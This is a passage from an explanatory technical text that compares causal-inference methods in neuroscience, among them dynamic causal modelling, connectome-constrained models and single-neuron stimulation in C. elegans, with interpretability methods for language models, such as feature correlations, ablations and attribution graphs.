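The ablation is harder to interpret when the directions overlap, as SAE directions often do. If d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.2, the ablation lowers B from 1.2c to c, a 17% drop, even though no component read A to compute B. A small effect in an ablation experiment may therefore reflect only the angle between two directions.

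### A feature that the residual stream carries forward

Now let A and B be the amounts along a single direction d, before and after one layer. Since the layer adds its output to the stream,

B = A + u,

where u is whatever the layer writes along d. If u is zero, A and B have a correlation of 1. This time ablating A removes B as well, so the arrow from A to B passes the test that the previous one failed. But the layer has done nothing to the feature. The correlation and the ablation both show that the feature persists, and neither is evidence of any new computation.

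Even when the correlation is 1, u can be nonzero. If the layer doubles the feature, then u = A and B = 2A, and the correlation is still 1. To tell whether u is zero, a researcher can measure it directly, or ablate A while holding the layer's output at its original value, so that only the residual stream can carry the change. Lower correlations are compatible with more computation by the layer. If u is independent of A, a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with u having 11% of A's variance.

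In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) correlated SAE features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They described a feature as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with one in the next layer, and found many such features. They followed a feature for panic through the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. However, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, with the share rising to 80% in the later layers.

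Other researchers describe features as more persistent across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most residual-stream features change relatively little between layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one SAE on all layers together. Over ten million tokens, most of its features were active at several layers, but on a single prompt most activations were confined to one layer. The number of edges that merely reflect persistence therefore seems to depend on how researchers match features and whether they study one prompt or many.

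### Correlation edges compared with ablation

Balcells and colleagues also tested a sample of feature pairs by ablating the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that the SAE's imperfections could not affect the result. More strongly correlated pairs showed larger effects on average, but the researchers call correlation only a weak indicator of causal effect. Features that the stream carries forward probably explain part of this relationship, since they have both very high correlations and large ablation effects. The test can also miss real influences. If either of two features is enough to activate a third, ablating one of them changes nothing.

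*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports much closer agreement in Geneformer, a transformer trained on single-cell data. For three pairs of layers, between 91% and 95% of the features that changed under ablation were also targets of co-activation edges. Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other. But the co-activation edges already reached between 89% and 95% of the 4,608 features in each target layer, so a random selection of features would have overlapped about as much. The two analyses also used different source features, with none in common, so they had no shared edges to compare.

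### Conditioning on all earlier activations

A researcher could meet the back-door requirement, which brain researchers cannot meet, by recording the entire residual stream just before a layer, at every token position, and conditioning on all of it. The prompt and all earlier layers affect what follows only through the stream, so none of them could remain as a hidden common cause. Conditioning on earlier activations would also avoid colliders that the layer's outputs feed, because the layer's computations cannot affect earlier activations. Two features that the layer computes separately from the same legal vocabulary would no longer appear connected.

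Conditioning on the stream after layer 3 would remove the false arrow between the two features that the MLP wrote together. But as in the ideal version of oCSE, nothing would be left to vary, so the true arrows would disappear too, including the one from a feature to its own continuation in the next layer. The researcher could not tell which of the removed arrows were true.

Conditioning on only part of the activation vector restores variation that conditioning on the full vector removes, but it may also leave a common cause uncontrolled. A researcher who conditions on SAE features instead of the full vector can do this unintentionally, because the features omit any common cause in the SAE's reconstruction error.

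## Fitting an explicit causal model and choosing among rivals

Conditioning starts from the recordings and tries to remove whatever is not a direct influence. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) instead starts with several candidate wirings. A researcher writes equations for each, describing how brain regions influence one another and how their activity produces the recorded signal, then compares how well the candidates account for the data. Researchers have recently fitted an explicit causal model to a language model's activations too.

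### The equations of dynamic causal modelling

The review *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes the original version of DCM, which is still the most popular one for fMRI. Its equation for neural activity is

ż = (A + Σ uⱼBⱼ) z + Cu.

Here z lists the activity of each region, ż is its rate of change, and u lists the experimental inputs, such as whether a picture is on the screen. The matrix A holds the fixed connections between regions. Each matrix Bⱼ shows how much input j strengthens or weakens those connections, and C shows which regions receive the inputs directly.

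Suppose a picture excites region 1, which drives region 2 more strongly when the person is paying attention:

ż₁ = −z₁ + u₁

ż₂ = (0.5 + 0.3u₂) z₁ − z₂

The input u₁ is 1 while the picture is on, and u₂ is 1 while the person attends. The terms −z₁ and −z₂ make activity die away. If the picture stays on, region 1 settles at 1, and region 2 settles at 0.5 without attention and 0.8 with it. The coefficient 0.5 belongs to A, the coefficient 0.3 to B, and the weight of 1 on u₁ to C.

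A second set of equations, the Balloon–Windkessel model, describes how each region's activity changes blood flow and oxygen to produce an fMRI signal. Its parameters, such as how quickly the signal decays, can differ between regions. DCM estimates them together with the connections, so it can attribute a late signal to slow blood vessels instead of late neural activity.

Every unknown quantity also needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over its possible values before seeing the data. Researchers base the priors for blood flow on earlier experiments. They must also choose the regions, usually ones that responded to the task, and the set of candidate wirings, called the *model space*. The review recommends fixing this set before the analysis, because leaving a wiring out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

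### Model evidence

DCM scores a model m by its *evidence*, the probability that it gave to the data y before seeing them:

p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ.

A model's evidence is the probability it assigns to the observed data, averaged over all values of its parameters θ and weighted by the prior. Adding a connection never worsens the model's best fit, but it makes the model spread its probability over more possible data sets. The evidence therefore increases with accuracy and decreases with complexity. The ratio of two models' evidence is the *Bayes factor*.

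The penalty depends on the prior. Suppose the data give a connection strength of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, which an ordinary test would call just significant. Compare a model without the connection to one that allows it, with a normal prior centred on zero. If s is the standard error, v the variance of the prior and â the estimate, the log Bayes factor in favour of the connection is

½ ln( s² / (s² + v) ) + ½ â² ( 1/s² − 1/(s² + v) ).

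For the same data, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a Bayes factor of 0.72, slightly against the connection. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 gives a Bayes factor of 2.2, slightly in favour.

Model evidence also cannot distinguish between models that predict the same recordings, such as Weichwald and Peters's two Gaussian models. Any difference in their evidence would come from the priors. In DCM, the additional information comes from the biophysical equations and the experimental inputs, whose timing the researcher knows. But a stimulus is not a targeted intervention on a region, and the researcher still has to assume or infer where it enters the network.

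### The exchange of 2011

Roebroeck, Formisano and Goebel had earlier used Granger causality to map influences across the brain. In *The identification of interacting networks in the brain using fMRI* (2011), they discussed both this method and DCM. They argued that researchers should consider more than a few brain structures, because two selected regions may appear to influence each other when a third, omitted region is responsible. In his comments on their paper, *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (2011), Friston called it a misconception that leaving out key regions makes DCM misleading. He wrote that effective connectivity can pass through omitted regions, and that estimates from part of a network often agree with those from the whole.

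This reply works for an omitted region that lies between two others. If region 1 drives region 2 through an unrecorded region, an arrow from 1 to 2 correctly predicts what stimulating region 1 would do. The reply fails if the omitted region is a confounder that drives both. Comparing models wouldn't expose the omission because, as Friston points out, adding a region in fMRI changes the data the model has to explain, and evidence can only rank models of the same data.

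Friston had a stronger argument against the regressions behind Granger causality when a network has three or more regions. In his example, region 2 has no direct connection to region 1, but it excites region 3, which inhibits region 1. If the scanner takes one image per unit of time, the regression weight from region 2 to region 1 is −0.044 instead of zero, because slow sampling makes the indirect influence look direct. DCM avoids this error by describing activity in continuous time. The error does not arise with only two regions, and Friston accepted Granger causality for exploratory work on pairs.

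They also disagreed about blood flow. Roebroeck and his co-authors warned that removing its effects depends heavily on assumptions. Friston agreed, but said that any sufficiently flexible model of the blood response would leave DCM's neural estimates largely unchanged. The neuroimaging researcher Daniel Handwerker later described a counterexample in an online discussion that Poldrack posted on his blog. In a small analysis, he had found that a modest, plausible difference in the dip after the response's peak could reverse the direction DCM inferred. Micah Allen, who defended DCM in the same discussion, replied that researchers can substitute a different model of the blood response and compare the evidence. This is an advantage over methods with no explicit measurement model, but it helps only if someone thinks of the right alternative and the data can distinguish it.

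Roebroeck and Friston then wrote the closing paper of the series together, *Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, 2011). They and their coauthors agreed that inferring influence requires a model of hidden neural activity, a model of its measurement, priors, and checks that the data can identify the parameters. They also distinguished temporal order, which Granger causality tests, from the effect of changing a cause. By then some versions of Granger causality also included measurement equations, so the methods had moved closer together. But researchers still could not tell whether any of their candidate models was good.

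### Large model spaces and poor fits

In 2012 Gabriele Lohmann and three colleagues criticized DCM on three grounds: the number of possible models, the validity of the selection procedure, and the difficulty of validating the result. With n regions there are n(n − 1) possible one-way connections, each present or absent. This gives 64 wirings for three regions, about a million for five, and more than 10²⁷ for ten. Choosing where inputs enter and which connections they change adds further possible models.

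DCM's developers have largely solved the computational part of this problem. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, described a method that fits only the largest model and uses that fit to approximate the evidence for every smaller one. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* instead fitted all 65,536 models in one space individually, ten times over, so that others could test search methods against the full results.

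Searching more models also means finding more close rivals. In *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010) had already warned that choosing a single best model becomes brittle when there are many candidates. They proposed comparing families, such as all models with serial processing against all models with parallel processing, and averaging the estimates within a family. This is sensible when the question concerns one feature of the wiring, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected structure is right, even when the true one is among the candidates. According to *There’s no such thing as a ‘true’ model*, Bayesian comparison of models fitted to simulated recordings can favour a more complex model than the one that generated the recordings.

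The argument about validation was about how well the winning model has to fit the data. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook* that a model with a poor fit can have more evidence than one with a good fit, in a passage Allen quoted on Poldrack's blog. If the data are pure measurement noise, the better model is the one with no signal in it. Poldrack took the reply to mean that a model explaining 0.1% of the variance would be fine as long as it beat its rival, which he called "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded". His laboratory had given up on DCM because the fits were so poor, though he acknowledged that the lab's rapid experimental designs might have been part of the cause.

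The 2013 reply shows that a good fit is not the goal, but the original criticism stands because a high Bayes factor doesn't show that either model is adequate. Suppose one model explains 1% of the variance in 1,000 independent data points and another explains 3%, with equal penalties for complexity. The Bayes factor is then about 27,000, far above the usual threshold of 20, although the better model leaves 97% of the variance unexplained. If an omitted region drives both recorded regions, the comparison could decisively favour a model with a connection between them that does not exist.

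Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) continued the exchange in *Response to commentaries on our paper*, but only evidence from outside the fitted data could settle this point. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* provides some evidence that DCM is reliable. From 48 candidates, DCM selected the same model for a group of people on two separate days, and a different one for Parkinson's patients who were off their medication. This repeatability suggests that the choice does not depend on noise, but it could still reflect errors that recur at every scan, such as a consistent difference in blood flow.

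DCM's supporters acknowledge this limit. *Dynamic causal modelling revisited* states that no model is true and that we can only infer that one is better than another. That standard is reasonable for summarizing data, but a surgeon deciding which region to silence needs to know whether the causal arrow in the better model is right.

### A causal model of language-model activations

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fit a causal model to the activations of one layer at successive tokens. They assume that the activation vector xₜ at token t is a linear mixture of hidden concepts zₜ, and that the concepts follow

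zₜ = Σ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ,

where the sum runs over delays τ of one or more tokens. The B matrices hold the effects of concepts at earlier tokens. (They are not the B matrices of DCM.) M holds the effects of concepts on one another at the same token, with no loops allowed, and ε is independent noise. The method learns the concepts and the matrices together, and penalizes non-zero entries in the matrices.

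DCM compares candidate wirings by their evidence. Song and colleagues instead use an identifiability theorem, under which only one set of concepts and arrows can produce the data, apart from the order and scale of the concepts. It has four main assumptions:

1. *Smooth, positive density.* Every combination of concept values is possible, and probabilities change smoothly from one combination to the next.
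2. *Sufficient variability.* Changing a concept's value two tokens back alters the distribution of later concepts in many independent ways.
3. *Sparsity.* No concept has a neighbour that is also linked to all its other neighbours. Three concepts linked only to one another would break this rule. Without it, a concept could be indistinguishable from a blend of itself and its neighbour.
4. *Different parents.* Two concepts that are linked at the same token do not have exactly the same causes at earlier tokens.

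The theorem also requires the fit to use as few links as possible. The first three assumptions identify the concepts, and the fourth identifies the direction of the arrows between them.

Gaussian noise would violate the second assumption in this linear model. Changing an earlier concept would then shift only the average of later ones, which could leave rival models indistinguishable, as Weichwald and Peters's two models were. Song and colleagues therefore model the noise with a Laplace distribution instead. Its density has a sharp corner at zero, so it does not quite meet the first assumption, but this is a minor problem compared with those in real transformers.

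On artificial data that followed the paper's equation, the method accurately recovered a small set of concepts and the arrows between them. It also scaled well. With 128 to 1,024 concepts and 50 million samples, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, whereas one earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 concepts and another could not go beyond 16. However, this larger test did not score the arrows, and its data were constructed to meet the method's assumptions.

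They next looked for known patterns in real text. In American legal documents, for example, "APPEALS" often comes before "AFFIRMED". They found the strongest pair of concepts specific to legal text and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The method scored 19.95 on legal text, 8.63 on XML and 2.66 on email. An SAE followed by a regression scored 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74.

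This score favours any method that sets most coefficients close to zero. If one of 10,000 coefficients is 0.5 and the rest are zero, the score is 100, but if the rest vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 1. Song and colleagues' method penalizes non-zero coefficients, and the regression apparently did not, so part of the difference may come from the penalty. A fairer comparison would use the same penalty for both methods.

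Finally, they trained the method on activations from Pythia-160m, a small open language model, over 50 million tokens of text. They allowed delays of up to 20 tokens and kept the largest coefficient for each pair of concepts. One arrow ran from words such as "senate" and "military" to formal verbs such as "deny" and "sign", with a coefficient of 0.99. Another ran from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them (0.81). Within a single token, a weak arrow ran from months to full dates (0.02). The features did about as well as ordinary SAE features on standard tests, but nobody intervened on the model to check the arrows.

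### Arrows between tokens in a single layer

Pythia's activation vectors have 768 numbers, but most of the reported examples use 3,072 concepts. Features computed from 768 numbers can vary in at most 768 independent directions, so most combinations of 3,072 values can never occur. This violates the first assumption and means that no linear map could recover all the concepts from the vector. Song and colleagues also ran a version with 768 concepts, which matches the theory, but the theorem does not cover the larger versions.

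A transformer does meet one requirement, because information can pass only from earlier tokens to later ones. Others are harder to satisfy. The transformer has no internal noise, so ε has to represent whatever each new word adds. One word can activate many concepts at once, which makes their noise terms dependent. The linear model's coefficients are the same at every token, whereas attention weights change with the text. Song and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are nonlinear, but defend the linear model as a tractable approximation that other interpretability work also relies on. That defense is fair for prediction, but it doesn't make the linear model's arrows causal.

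The biggest problem is that all the concepts come from the same layer. The activation at token 20 after layer 6 depends on activations before layer 6, at token 20 and earlier tokens, but not on the activation at token 19 after layer 6. If someone ablates the "appeals" concept after this layer while the model reads a fixed document, the "affirmed" concept at a later token in the same layer will not change. The true effect of every delayed arrow is therefore zero, whatever its coefficient. If the model were writing the text, the ablation might change the next word and so affect later activations, but Song and colleagues used existing text.

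Like Bhalla and colleagues' couplings, the same-token arrows link features computed in parallel from one activation vector, so they cannot represent one concept acting on another.

The delayed arrows could still reflect computation in earlier layers, but regularities in the text are enough to produce them. For example, a network with no attention could have one unit that is active only on "appeals" and another that is active only on "affirmed". If "affirmed" immediately follows "appeals" 50% of the time and other words 1% of the time, a regression of the second unit on the first at the previous token will give a coefficient of 0.49, although the network moves no information between tokens. Applying the method to a network like this would show how many of Pythia's arrows appear even when no information moves between tokens. Until someone does this, the arrows are best read as a summary of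 which concepts follow which in the text.

### Many explanations of one small network

Song and colleagues need strong assumptions to get a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether uniqueness comes more easily in a tiny network with known weights and unlimited interventions. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search almost completely. It computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

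First they searched for circuits by deleting parts of the network and running what was left. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, then tried to interpret every neuron in each one as a logic gate. Often more than one interpretation fits. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", but an AND gate if only 2 does. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer.

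They also worked in the other direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

For each formula, they looked for groups of neurons that corresponded to its intermediate gates. They tested each match with a form of activation patching. They gave the gate and the matching neurons the values they take on another input, then checked that the formula and the network gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for every formula, so even this test could not show which formula the network uses.

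The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

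Lenient criteria explain some of this abundance. Running a circuit by itself shows that it could do the task, not that the full network relies on it. Adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would make researchers account for the parts they leave out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that intervened on the network itself.

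This uncertainty differs from the one in DCM, where the brain's wiring is unknown and rival models disagree about it. Méloux and colleagues know every weight in the XOR network and can calculate the result of any intervention exactly. The rival explanations are different high-level descriptions of the same known mechanism.

### When several answers are harmless

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own findings. If an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and how to control it, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

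In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good support for this reply in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, a prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The five conditions differed only in word frequency, with four bands from fairly rare to very common and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, for a total of 75.

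To find a circuit, they patched the model's connections one at a time, using activations from a prompt with the repetition scrambled, and deleted each connection whose patching barely changed the output. The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. Someone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

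Tests of what the circuits do suggested otherwise. Connections found only in one band's circuits also helped with words from other bands. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands. Even repeated extractions within a single band gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that the models have redundant paths, so small differences in the sample determine which path the deletion procedure keeps.

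A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference in those six. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed differences in accuracy of less than about one to three percentage points. The tests also did not cover individual token positions or features within a component.

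The results depended on how strictly the researchers tested a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search deleted. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and hid the differences between circuits.

Whether non-uniqueness matters therefore depends on the question. Any of the copying circuits is a reasonable guide to how the model handles both rare and common words, but none supports the claim that a particular connection is the only route. In DCM, rival models can predict different results for an experiment that someone might perform. For the epileptic rats, a model in which the cortex drives the seizures predicts that silencing the cortex will stop them, while a model in which the striatum drives them does not.

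## Adding known wiring to activity data

A wiring diagram can rule out some rival models before anyone fits them. If no fibres led from the striatum to the cortex, even through other regions, a model in which the striatum drives the cortex would be hard to defend. If the diagram comes from tracing fibres instead of correlating signals, shared inputs also cannot create false connections in it. But anatomy has helped these inferences less than we might expect. *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* (Weinberger and Colombo, 2018) quotes Friston's 2011 remark that there was "remarkably little evidence" that quantitative anatomical data helped researchers infer effective connectivity.

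### What anatomy leaves open

Friston pointed to one exception, a 2009 study by Stephan and colleagues. They used DCM on four visual regions, two in each hemisphere, and estimated from diffusion scans how likely it was that a fibre tract joined each pair. They then used these probabilities to set the width of the prior for each connection strength, and compared about sixty versions of the model. Seven of the ten versions with the most evidence, including the top six, gave wider priors to connections where a tract was more likely, which made it easier to find an influence there.

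Weinberger and Colombo think this is a sensible use of anatomy but point out that it does not remove the limits of model evidence. The scans only improved the estimates within a causal structure the researchers had already assumed.

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not determine the strength of many connections, because strength can change while the wiring stays the same. In 1973 Bliss and Lømo reported that rapid electrical stimulation of a pathway into the rabbit hippocampus could strengthen the receiving cells' responses for a long time. The effect varied widely, and only 9 of the 35 pathways they stimulated showed lasting changes on all three measures. They used known anatomy to place the electrodes, but they had to stimulate the pathway to discover the change.

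### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have known its wiring for decades. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared this wiring with the effects of stimulating individual neurons. They engineered the worms' neurons to be activated by light and to carry a fluorescent indicator of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron and recorded how the others responded.

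Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. They call these pairs functionally connected, but note that the connections are effective ones, since a signal may travel through other neurons. A separate test identified pairs with reliably no response, but many pairs passed neither test, so the other 94% can't all be counted as unconnected.

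The results partly matched the wiring. Directly wired neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons further apart in the diagram, but the test classed a large fraction of directly wired pairs as having no response. The definitions may explain some of this mismatch. Randi and colleagues counted two neurons as wired if even one of four mapped worms had a single contact between them, and pairs with a weak influence could be classed as having no response.

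They also simulated the stimulation experiments, using synapse counts for the strength of each connection and gene expression for its sign. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs R² was below zero, meaning the predictions did worse than assigning every pair the average response. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor when the model allowed only connections in the wiring diagram.

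One reason is that neurons can communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that diffuse to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron with which it has no direct contact. These responses were weak or absent in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of chemical release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only in this way. One neuron may therefore influence another even if the wiring diagram has no arrow between them.

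The stimulation data also predicted the correlations in the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical model did, and much better than synapse counts alone. However, the experiment used immobilized worms whose genetic modifications made them much less active than ordinary worms even when free to move. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also account for some of its errors, but not for RID's strong effects on neurons it does not contact.

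A later study, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, still describes the relationship between the worm's wiring and its activity as unresolved, but cites evidence that highly connected neurons help predict brain-wide correlations and that inhibiting several of them disrupts those correlations. Wiring can therefore be informative about the whole network even where it is a poor guide to individual pairs of neurons.

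### Models built on a connectome

A *connectome* is a complete wiring diagram. Suppose that neuron A drives B and B drives C, that both connections have a known strength of 1, and that B and C each multiply their input by an unknown gain. If we record only A and C and find that C is always twice A, the two gains multiply to 2. B's gain could be 2 and C's 1, or the other way round. Raising B by 1 would raise C by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second. If we also recorded B, we could work out both gains.

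Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger simulated networks. They used a "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and gave a "student" network the same wiring, but not the properties of the individual neurons, such as their gains. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then tested its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult circuit that tracks head direction.

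With the connectome, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance. The number required depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Without the connectome, prediction failed. This is an encouraging answer to Mehler and Kording's concern about unrecorded neurons. If the wiring is known and each neuron has two unknown properties, a network of 1,000 neurons has 2,000 unknowns instead of a million.

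With too few recordings, different students can match the recorded neurons but predict different activity for the others. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which additional neurons to record to reduce this uncertainty. But their students had the teacher's exact wiring, whereas the worm's wiring diagram omits an entire form of communication between neurons.

Training a model on a task can supply some of the missing information. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) built a model from the fly's visual connectome and trained it to detect motion. The model predicted the responses of individual neurons, even though it left out electrical synapses and chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. These omissions may matter less in the fly's visual system than in the worm. Responses to images may also be easier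 to predict than responses to direct stimulation of a single neuron.

### Computing a contribution from the weights

A language model's weights include the exact strength and sign of every connection, and its components cannot influence one another by any other route. If one component adds to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, a researcher can calculate the first component's direct contribution to the second by multiplying the first's activation by the weight along the path between them.

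Suppose the residual stream has three numbers. An early feature D adds its activation to the first and second. Feature A reads the first number and adds its activation to the third. On one prompt D is 2, so A is also 2. The table shows three versions of a later feature, T.

| What T reads | Direct contribution of D | Direct contribution of A | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second number | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
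| The third number | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Half of each | 2 × ½ = 1 | 2 × ½ = 1 | 2 |

D, A and T are equal on every prompt in all three versions, so no analysis of their activations could distinguish the versions. The weights show that A acts on T in the second and third versions but only shares a driver with it in the first. Ablating A would leave T at 2 in the first version, 0 in the second and 1 in the third, as the contributions predict.

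Conditioning on D could not have revealed this, because A does not vary once D is known. The calculation from weights does not need A to vary, so it works on a single prompt. It also works across token positions. If A is at an earlier token and an attention head copies A's output with an attention weight of 0.25, A's contribution in the second version falls to 2 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.5.

The MLPs make this harder in a real transformer, because their outputs are not proportional to their inputs. The weight along a path through an MLP therefore depends on everything else the MLP receives. A researcher could end each path at an MLP neuron and treat each neuron as a separate component, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

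### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) deals with this problem by replacing the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a separate network trained to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, using features of which only a few are active at a time. A transcoder approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations at one point in the model. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

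The *replacement model* is the transformer with its MLPs replaced in this way. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues selected prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that very easy predictions would not inflate the score.

To study one prompt, they make two further changes:

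- They add *error terms*, constants equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions on that prompt.
- They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream.

With these changes, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms would ensure this match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

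All the direct paths between features are now linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the sum of the weights along every direct path, including paths through attention heads. These edges form an *attribution graph*, which also includes the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Ameisen and colleagues then remove the parts with little influence on the output, typically about nine-tenths of the nodes.

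For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right letter in the right position. Those letter features in turn feed a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole.

Cross-layer features also simplify graphs by merging features that repeat across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. But it also left out a loop that appeared in the per-layer graph, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If the original model contains this loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

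Anthropic has released software for making these graphs. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps a model takes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that process images as well as text.

### What the graphs leave out

A graph computed with frozen attention does not show why the model moves information from one token to another. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", probably because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model determined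 that 1945 was correct.

Error terms have edges leading out of them but none leading in, so influence can't be traced back past them. In one representative graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error terms. The share from error terms can be much larger for unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

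The graphs also normally include only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

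### Connections that never matter in practice

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also wanted connections that hold across prompts, so they calculated a *virtual weight* between each pair of features. This weight measures how much one feature's outputs, passing directly through the residual stream, would raise or lower the other's input.

Many of these weights are large but seem to have no effect in practice. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and a chess feature might connect strongly to a tax law feature even if no text activates both. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call these links *interference*, but acknowledge that those tokens may not have included rare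 texts where the links matter.

To discount these links, they bring back co-activation. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, their adjusted weight is

V · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E denotes an average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting tokens more heavily when the target is more active. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source's weighted average is 20.

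The adjustment made the strongest connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. It cannot create a connection where the virtual weight is zero, so the adjusted map is safer than one based on co-activation alone. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many tiny weights became strong after the adjustment, so the ranking of connections depends heavily on which features the text activates together. A shared driver of two features can therefore still make a negligible connection between them look important.

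Inhibition causes the opposite error. If a source has a weight of −10 and always silences its target, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the more likely this method is to miss the connection.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

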